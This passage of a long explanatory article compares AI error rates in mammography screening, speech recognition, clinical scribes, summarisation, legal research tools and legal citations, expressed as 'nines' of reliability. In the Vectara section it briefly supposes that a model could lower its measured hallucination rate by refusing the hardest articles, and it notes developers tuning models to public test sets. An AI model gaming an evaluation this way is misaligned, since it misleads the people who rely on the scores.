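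These rates are statistically adjusted because some radiologists read the "normal" mammograms in Vara's software and then switched to their old program for the others, which gave the group without AI more of the suspicious cases. Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the recall rate was 44.5 with AI and 38.4 without. Several other analyses by the team gave similar results, but randomisation would have been more convincing.

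The safety net contributed directly to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of those in the AI group. The study had no data on interval cancers, so there is no sensitivity figure to compare with MASAI's. Ductal carcinoma in situ, the main kind of in situ cancer, rose much more, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, so overdiagnosis is a more serious concern than in MASAI.

### Mammograms cleared without a radiologist

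Radiologists could save the most time by not reading low-risk mammograms at all. PRAIM provides an estimate of the risk, because radiologists did read the ones that the software had tagged as normal. They found cancer in 45 of 262,055:

45 ÷ 262,055 = 0.00017, or 3.8 nines per cleared mammogram

45 ÷ 2,881 cancers found at screening = 0.016, or 1.8 nines per cancer

Eisemann and colleagues simulated a programme in which nobody read the mammograms tagged as normal. The increase in detection over ordinary reading fell from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls were 15% lower than without AI.

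The AITIC trial tested this approach on 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Two radiologists read every examination without AI. In a separate process for the same examinations, Transpara cleared those it scored from 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI process found 228 cancers, compared with 198 without AI, and required 64% fewer readings by radiologists. But recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, and the trial could not show that this rise was within its 5% margin.

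Transpara cleared 19,917 examinations, including 11 in which the ordinary process found cancer. That is 3.3 nines per cleared examination, or 1.4 nines per cancer based on the 252 cancers that either process found. Nine of the 11 examinations used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although tomosynthesis examinations made up fewer than half of the total.

Both studies count only the cancers that radiologists noticed and leave out interval cancers among the cleared women, so the true miss rates must be higher.

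### AI as the only reader

Several studies have compared a network's own decisions with those of radiologists. The largest described here, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's system on the past mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Google researchers took part. Over the next 39 months, which included the following screening round, 2,001 of the women were diagnosed with cancer. Google's system flagged 54.1% of them at the first screening, and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The system's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% compared with 95.2% for the reader.

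The answer depends heavily on which cancers count. The system flagged 91.3% of the 876 cancers found at the first screening, 25.0% of the 336 interval cancers and 25.1% of the 789 found at the next screening:

0.913 × 876 + 0.250 × 336 + 0.251 × 789 ≈ 1,082 of 2,001, or 54.1%

The same network therefore has 1.1 nines per cancer by the narrow definition and 0.3 by the broad one. The narrow definition favours human readers, because they found all the cancers it includes. But under the broad definition, flagging a woman who later had cancer counts as a success even if the network marked the wrong spot. Among the interval cancers it flagged, the network marked the exact lesion in 58%. Further tests at the time might also have found nothing, even when the network flagged the woman.

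The table includes two other studies. The American one, reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), compared a commercial system with radiologists' original decisions on 26,693 examinations. The Norwegian one, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, counted a cancer as flagged if it received the highest of ten possible scores.

| Study | Cancers counted | Share flagged by AI alone | Nines per cancer | Human comparison |
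|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Found at screening | 91.3% | 1.1 | |
| UK | Found within 39 months | 54.1% | 0.3 | 43.7% (first reader) |
| US | Found within one year | 74.4% | 0.6 | 88.6% |
| Norway, newer version | Found at screening | 93.5% | 1.2 | |
| Norway, newer version | Interval cancers | 44.5% | 0.3 | |

The Norwegian study also tested an older version of the same model. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but to no more of the interval cancers (44.5% and 45.0%). The paper suggests that the accuracy of AI reading alone may be reaching a plateau, which fits the Swiss finding that most interval cancers leave nothing visible on the earlier mammogram.

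Laboratory comparisons can make networks look better than they are in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI beat radiologists when they read a selected set of mammograms in a test, but was about equal to radiologists' original decisions in real screening.

Radiologists and networks don't miss all the same cancers, so combining them helps. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's system. One human and the system caught 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that two humans had caught.

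### Moving a network to new hospitals

After the retrospective test, Kelly and colleagues ran Google's system on new patients at 12 London sites, without letting it affect their care. They had set its thresholds using mammograms from about 2016, and the new ones dated from 2023 and 2024. The network would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the network's recall rates fell to 6.7% at the first service and 10% at the second, where the rate was still about twice the human one.

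The network could still tell cancers from healthy breasts about as well as before. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.98 in both periods. But the scores themselves had changed, so the old threshold was no longer suitable. New equipment was one likely cause. Even in the older data, the network recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer model of machine, compared with 6.3% of those X-rayed on the older model from the same manufacturer.

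Hospitals can correct a poor threshold once they notice it. A sudden rise in recalls is obvious within weeks, but a rise in missed cancers could take years to show up because there are fewer than ten cancers per 1,000 women at each screening and interval cancers appear only later.

A network's ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts can also vary. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI reading alone. Its 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.73 to 0.96. With an AUC of 0.73, a network would rank a healthy woman as more likely to have cancer than a woman with the disease in 27% of such pairs, compared with 4% at 0.96. Neither publication year nor study design explained the spread, so the meta-analysis recommends that each screening programme test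 a system on its own patients before relying on it.

### When the radiologist and the software disagree

A radiologist using AI can err by rejecting a correct warning or trusting an incorrect all-clear. Radiologists reject many warnings. In MASAI, they recalled only 39% of the 655 women in the highest risk group, despite instructions to recall all but obvious false alarms. Recalling the other 400 would have raised total recalls by about a third. In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net warnings they saw. Eisemann and colleagues can't yet tell how many of the women with rejected warnings had cancer.

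The effect of an incorrect all-clear is harder to detect. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag or warning. Among the mammograms tagged as normal, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the group without AI. We would expect this if the tag made radiologists less watchful. But the rates are based on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists chose which mammograms to read with AI, so the difference could have other causes.

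In AITIC, the ordinary process found 24 cancers that the AI process missed. Transpara had cleared 11 of them, so two radiologists had read each of the other 13 with AI support and missed it. Misleading scores may have contributed to those 13 misses, but radiologists often disagree with one another even without AI.

Designers can reduce the risk by controlling when radiologists see the software's output. PRAIM's warnings appeared only after a radiologist had made a decision. MASAI showed its risk scores before the decision, in the hope that radiologists would be more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. Lång told Allegretto that her team is now running Transpara on the mammograms of the women screened without AI, to test whether the scores had this effect.

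### Using AI to choose women for MRI

Some cancers don't show on a mammogram, however well it is read, but a network may still detect signs of high risk. The ScreenTrustMRI trial randomly assigned women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared, but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, to have an MRI scan or not. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* gives the main outcome as an advanced cancer within 27 months, meaning an interval cancer, or an invasive tumour that was larger than 15 millimetres or had spread to the lymph nodes.

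*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among the women who had MRI. That is an improvement of at least 0.7 nines for this high-risk group, as much as AI-supported mammogram reading achieved per cancer in MASAI. Women whose cancers are invisible on a mammogram and whose AI scores are low do not benefit.

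## Speech recognition: word errors, human parity claims and invented text

A speech recognition program makes a decision about every word, whereas a screening programme makes one about each woman, so speech recognition errors are common and quick to count. Most do no harm, but the standard measure counts harmless and dangerous errors equally.

### Word error rate

To measure word error rate (WER), researchers line up the program's transcript with a reference transcript written by people. They count the words that the program substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

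WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a doctor dictates these ten words, "please do not give her the fifteen milligram tablet today". One program writes "please do give her the fifty milligram tablet again today". It deleted "not", substituted "fifty" for "fifteen" and inserted "again", so its WER is 3/10, or 30%. Another writes "do not give her a fifteen milligram tablet for today". It deleted "please", substituted "a" for "the" and inserted "for". Both programs have the same WER, equivalent to 0.5 nines per word, but only the first transcript could hurt the patient.

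Even a low WER leaves many errors in a long recording. At 5%, a ten-minute conversation of 1,500 words has about 75.

### Thirty years of telephone calls

The best-known test of conversational speech is Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls from the 1990s in which strangers discuss a set topic. According to *Learning string edit distance*, programs got more than 45% of its words wrong in the summer of 1996, although the same technology had a WER below 5% on speech read aloud. In the table below, the figures for 2000 to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015), and the later ones come from the Microsoft and IBM papers discussed after the table.

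| Year | Developer | WER on Switchboard | Nines per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Various | above 45% | below 0.3 |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | 0.7 |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | 0.8 |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 1.1 |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 1.2 |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5% | 1.3 |
| 2021 | IBM | 5.0% | 1.3 |

The word error rate fell about tenfold over 25 years. This comparison is approximate because the tests did not all use the same calls. The systems up to 2004 used older statistical methods, and those from 2015 onwards used deep neural networks.

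### The dispute over human parity

In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a WER of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for people on Switchboard. The system also made slightly fewer errors than people on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives.

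Researchers had long quoted 4% as the human error rate, but Xiong and colleagues found that this figure came from a "personal communication" with no supporting data. They measured the rate themselves by adding the test calls, without comment, to the recordings that Microsoft sent to a transcription company every week. One person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript.

IBM's researchers thought 5.9% was high for human transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues had three chosen transcribers work on the same calls and a fourth check all of their work. The best of the three got 5.1% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. By that standard, neither company's system had reached human accuracy.

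| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's system, 2021 | 5.0% | 10.0% |

Stolcke and Droppo (2017) replied for Microsoft in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They accepted that IBM had tried much more thoroughly to find the limits of human accuracy, but pointed out that more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would do even better. IBM had also picked its best transcriber by their score on the test itself. IBM's transcribers could listen to whole conversations, while Microsoft's transcribers, like its system, were given separate fragments. Hearing the whole conversation probably helped most on CallHome, where family members refer to things a stranger can't guess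 from one sentence.

So one company had measured human errors in an ordinary commercial transcript, and the other in a very careful one. Their human error rates on Switchboard differed by 0.8 percentage points, more than the gap between person and machine in either study. A claim of human parity therefore means little unless readers know how carefully the humans transcribed. An ordinary transcript is a reasonable benchmark for subtitles, but a court record or a prescription calls for a careful one.

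Saon and colleagues also objected that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, so a system could have learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on their own system, which had an average WER of 5.9% for the familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed nearly the same difference (6.0% and 7.7%), so the four new speakers were probably just harder to understand.

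People and machines also made similar mistakes, mostly on short words such as "and" and "in". The main exception was that Microsoft's system often mistook "uh", which a speaker uses to keep their turn, for "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on. When Stolcke and Droppo showed conference visitors pairs of transcripts, the visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials (53%), hardly better than guessing.

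IBM's 2021 system finally made fewer errors on Switchboard than IBM's best human transcriber. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) wrote that they had practically reached the limit of the benchmark. On CallHome, the system still made nearly 50% more errors than IBM's best transcriber.

### Current systems

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems, which covered 86 systems by March 2026. Cohere's model led then with an average WER of 5.42% over eight English test sets, and a few newer models have since done slightly better. The model's WER varied widely with the type of recording. Cohere (2026) reports 1.25% on clearly recorded audiobooks, 8.15% on meetings and 10.84% on companies' earnings calls, or 1.9, 1.1 and 1.0 nines per word. On recordings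 longer than 30 seconds, the best system on the leaderboard averaged 7.32%.

These scores may make the systems look more accurate than they are, because the test recordings are public and developers can tune their models to them. In May 2026 the leaderboard added private recordings that include spontaneous conversation and several accents (Hugging Face, *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). The default ranking still leaves them out. The scoring also ignores punctuation, capital letters and fillers such as "um".

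*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on short sentences that Americans had read aloud. The most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a WER of 4.7% on the original recordings and only 7.4% after the researchers added noise as loud as the speech. When they blanked out 30% of the audio instead, its WER rose to 33.9%, but no listener could have recovered every missing word.

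### Gaps between speakers

Error rates also depend on who is speaking. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. It used 2,141 clips from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

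The gap between Black and white speakers is small in nines per word (0.5 against 0.7) but much larger per clip, because the errors cluster. If a transcript with a WER above 50% is unusable, the systems failed on 23% of Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of white speakers' clips, or 0.6 nines against 1.8, a difference of more than an order of magnitude.

Koenecke and colleagues examined whether vocabulary or pronunciation explained the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers. The systems' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words that either group used, and publicly available language models predicted the Black speakers' words slightly better. But the gap was just as wide when both groups said identical phrases, which suggests that the systems had trouble with pronunciation. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used fewer features of African American Vernacular English than those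 at the other two sites, and the systems transcribed their speech about as accurately as that of white Californians. Dialect seems to explain a good part of the gap.

Newer models make far fewer errors for everyone, but the gap between Black and white speakers remains. In the tests by Ginjala and colleagues, where all speakers read the same sentences, Black speakers had the highest WER with all nine models. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong and 2.8% of white speakers' words. This gap is smaller than the 2020 gap in percentage points (under 6, compared with 16) but larger as a ratio (3, compared with just under 2). The recordings are too different for this to show a trend. With OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, the rates were 10.2% and 9.4%, a difference small enough to be explained by chance. The rates were this close mainly because Whisper did much worse than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B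 on white speakers.

Accent gaps don't reliably close as models improve. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. The word error rate for a minority accent sometimes rose from one generation of systems to the next, by as much as 65 points. But the systems came from different companies with different aims, so such a rise doesn't necessarily mean that any company's product got worse.

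Children's speech is also harder to transcribe than adults' speech, and *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites evidence that this gap persists in Whisper models of every size.

### Invented text

Some programs hallucinate whole sentences that nobody spoke. In these programs, one part of the network, the encoder, turns the sound into numbers, and another, the decoder, writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece to fit both the sound and the text so far. The sound determines most of these choices when speech is clear but almost none during silence, when the decoder may write whatever was common in its training transcripts, such as "Thank you for watching!" It can also write the same phrase over and over, because each repetition makes another more likely.

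In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when transcribing real speech. They took 13,140 short clips from interviews with Americans, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In spring 2023 they ran every clip through Whisper twice. Because invented text usually changed between runs, they searched for clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said. They then checked these clips by hand.

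They confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%, which is 1.8 nines per clip. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the others, probably because people with aphasia pause for longer. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up names or illnesses, or links to websites. One speaker said that somebody had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Over both runs:

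312 × 0.38 ÷ 26,280 transcripts ≈ 0.0045, or 2.3 nines per transcript

The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times.

Invented text barely raises the word error rate (WER). The clips averaged about 14 words, so ten invented words in one clip out of 100 would add only 0.7 percentage points. If nobody speaks, WER is undefined because it divides by the number of words spoken.

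OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and that December Whisper invented text on only 12 of the 187 clips. In the spring, it had invented text in 83% of the runs on those clips, so chance can't explain the drop. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented nothing on the same 187 clips, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. This was a weak test because they had selected the clips for Whisper's failures, and other systems might fail on different ones.

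Later studies found the problem in other companies' models. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of recordings that contained only noise. The paper's own model, which is trained to recognise sound too unclear to transcribe, did so for 4.5%. The developers of the model that led the leaderboard in March 2026 advise users to filter out silence first, because the model tends to produce text for it.

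How often Whisper itself invents text depends heavily on the test sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the recordings in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues found that it wrote text for 86.9% of recordings. They reduced this to 27.3%, which is still only 0.6 nines per recording, by adjusting the encoder's internal signals, with little loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of over 80%.

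A larger model can insert more words that were never spoken. On Indian-accented speech, Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 1.5 for the medium-sized version. Some insertions changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Five newer models that use a full language model as the decoder each inserted fewer than 3.1 words per 100 on the same recordings, so a decoder that is better at predicting text does not necessarily insert more words.

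Whisper's faults can also spread, because developers train other models on its transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out.

### Errors in clinical notes

If a drug dose were as likely to go wrong as any other word, a system with a WER of 5% would get one dose in 20 wrong. That is 1.3 nines per dose, within the SIL 1 band for industrial safety functions. The real rate could be much lower, because short words account for many of the errors, or much higher, because drug names are rare and hard to recognise. In a Dutch-language cardiology clinic described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, the software transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun.

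That clinic uses an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. A scribe can mishear the conversation, and the language model that writes the note can then leave things out or add things nobody said. After one patient talked about their cancer history, the draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, which is not a cardiologist's decision.

Omissions seem to be the most widespread fault. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for primary care and found omissions in all of them. The transcripts were mostly accurate, and none of the products got a name or a number wrong.

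In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British GPs who use AI scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. About half called the errors insignificant or minor. These estimates come from memory and exclude any errors the GPs overlooked.

The commentary *Beyond human ears* puts the rate of invented content in AI-written notes at around 1% to 3% (2 to 1.5 nines) in studies with relatively low rates. It warns that published rates vary significantly with how studies define invented content, because some count only false statements and others also count omissions.

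A more useful count would cover only errors that could harm a patient. In the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and evaluated 356 of them, rating each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. If they had found no dangerous errors in those 356 notes, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below about 0.8% per note, or about two nines. If they had evaluated all 7,545 and found none, the limit would be about 0.04%, or 3.4 nines.

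## Invented content in summaries, legal research and citations

An AI scribe can add advice to a doctor's note that the doctor never gave, and Whisper can add a sentence that nobody spoke. Language models also invent things in other kinds of writing, and people use the word "hallucination" for at least three different failures. A summary may contradict the original article or add something that isn't in it. An answer from memory may be false. A citation may name a source that doesn't exist, or a real one that doesn't support the claim.

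Researchers usually count unfaithful summaries per summary, false answers per question and false citations per citation. Some also count per claim, meaning a single statement that a reader could check, which gives a much lower error rate for the same text. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that look up passages of law and then write an answer. On questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the system with the lowest error rate per claim used OpenAI's GPT-5 and made about 18 claims per answer. On average, 1.5% of the claims in an answer lacked support or contradicted the evidence, but 30 of the 149 answers contained at least one such claim:

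0.015 per claim, or 1.8 nines

30 ÷ 149 = 0.20 per answer, or 0.7 nines

A lawyer who acts on a whole answer needs the rate per answer.

### Summaries

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from business documents, has ranked language models on the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023. It gives each model a set of articles and tells it to summarise them using only the information they contain. A second neural network, trained to detect hallucinations, compares each summary with its article and scores the summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

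Vectara leaves refusals out of this rate, so a model could lower its rate by refusing to summarise the hardest articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its list of the best 25 includes only models that summarised at least 95%.

By late 2025 the leading models scored so similarly that the ranking no longer separated them well. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some of them far longer, and about half of them on complex material such as technical manuals. The rates rose because the test was harder, so comparing the old and new rates doesn't show whether models improved.

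When the new version launched, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3% (1.5 nines per summary). Google's much more capable Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, had a rate of 13.6% (0.9 nines). GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results show that a more capable model is not necessarily more faithful to a text. One possible reason is that the instructions forbid outside knowledge, so a model can lose marks for adding a true fact from memory.

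The checker also makes mistakes. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that an earlier version of it detected hallucinations better than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, but those are old models and Vectara sells the checker. Even the best detectors have been right only about half the time on summaries chosen because they are hard to judge.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. For two models with true rates of 1% and 3%, it would report:

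0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 5.8%

0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.05 ≈ 7.3%

One model is three times as faithful as the other, but their reported rates are close together. Even a perfect model would have a reported error rate of 5%, so no model could score above 1.3 nines with this checker.

### Short factual questions

Questions with short answers are easier to mark and let markers separate wrong answers from refusals. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 such questions on 42 topics in areas including law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The version released in October 2026 dropped questions that had become too easy.

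In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, at 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is third with 46. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than any other model. The published scores are enough to work out roughly what each does with 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Nines per question (wrong answers only) |
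|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 0.7 |

Gemini knows somewhat less, or is less willing to say what it knows, but gives a wrong answer about a fifth as often.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A model that declined every question would therefore score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%. Claude Fable 5.1's works out at 22 ÷ 32, or about 69%, although it answers only 22% of all the questions wrongly.

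The questions are deliberately difficult, so people asking ordinary questions should get fewer wrong answers. Models don't seem to have memorised the published questions, because 86 models scored almost the same on them as on the questions Artificial Analysis keeps private.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

Lawyers rarely need to rely on what a model learned in training, because the main legal databases sell research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

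Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these claims at Stanford in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), using 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose ones to suit the result. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy depended on a particular court or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

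The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said, and as incomplete if the tool refused or gave a correct answer without citing support for the main points. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85.4% of them, so by this measure the grades have less than one nine of reliability.

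| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Nines per question | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 0.8 | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 0.5 | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 0.8 | 45% |

When Ask Practical Law AI gave a complete answer, it was about as unreliable as Westlaw's tool. It looks as safe as Lexis+ AI per question only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for false statements.

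Most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues describe involve real sources. Westlaw's tool summarised a Supreme Court decision as the opposite of what the court had decided. It also described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which is impossible on a question of federal law. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by someone else. LexisNexis's promise could still be literally true, since the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read the source to notice them.

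Retrieval did reduce hallucinations. GPT-4, which had no database to search, hallucinated more often than the legal tools, and earlier work found that general-purpose models hallucinated at rates of 58% to 82% on legal questions. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", to make its answers comparable with the legal tools' answers. This may have encouraged it to guess, so the comparison could overstate the benefit of retrieval.

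### The vendors' replies and newer tests

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that researchers should use its products for their intended purpose. The company then gave the Stanford team access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

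Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Customers may well ask easier questions than the Stanford team did, but trick questions don't explain the result, because hallucination rates were also high on the study's general legal questions. An accuracy of 90% is one nine, the minimum for the least strict industrial safety level.

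Lerner reported that LexisNexis told Law360 its internal research had found a lower hallucination rate than Stanford's. LexisNexis also advertised the Stanford study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. It released a new version of its tool after the test. The Stanford figures therefore describe products from spring 2024, although the journal version, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), repeats them.

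Unlike the earlier Stanford study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared AI products with lawyers. It put 200 American legal research questions to three specialised products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. The AI products beat the lawyers, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The results don't include Lexis or Westlaw, and at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to look too good.

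In 2026, Das and colleagues built and tested eight systems, combining two search methods with four language models. Depending on the system, 20% to 48% of answers about the GDPR contained at least one bad claim. The worst system used a small open model, but the search method also made a large difference. With GPT-5, 20% of answers contained a bad claim when the system searched by keyword and 36% when it searched by meaning.

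They also found high hallucination rates on questions with false premises, whereas Magesh and colleagues at Stanford had found that tools were most accurate on those questions. The grading may explain some of the difference, because the Stanford team gave credit on these questions when a tool declined to answer and reported finding no relevant sources.

### Invented citations

The earliest measurements of invented citations came from academic writing. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study by Walters and Wilder, who had two models write short literature reviews and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

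Legal citations also improved at first, but the improvement did not last. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then looked up more than 8,000 case citations in legal databases. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

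| Model | Invented citations | Nines per citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, best version of mid-2024 | 1.23% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% | 1.2 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the rise between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 (p = 0.001). One possible cause is that GPT-3.5 mostly cited famous cases, while later models cite more obscure ones. Later models also cite more cases per document, which increases the chance that a document contains at least one invention. If a brief has 20 citations and the errors are independent, that chance is:

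1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰ ≈ 22% at GPT-4o's rate

1 − (1 − 0.0657)²⁰ ≈ 74% at GPT-5.1's rate

Models also invent more on obscure subjects in other tests. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) compared questions on Saudi Arabia's data protection law with questions on the GDPR, and 82 of the 90 invented citations concerned the Saudi law. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one.

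All these rates depend on the database used to check the citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) corrects its own earlier version, which had reported that 13% to 21% of legal citations were hallucinated. The automatic checker had flagged 54 different citations from one system, and all 54 turned out to be real articles of law that were missing from the checker's index. The true rate was at most a fraction of a percent, so the incomplete index had inflated the measured rate more than tenfold.

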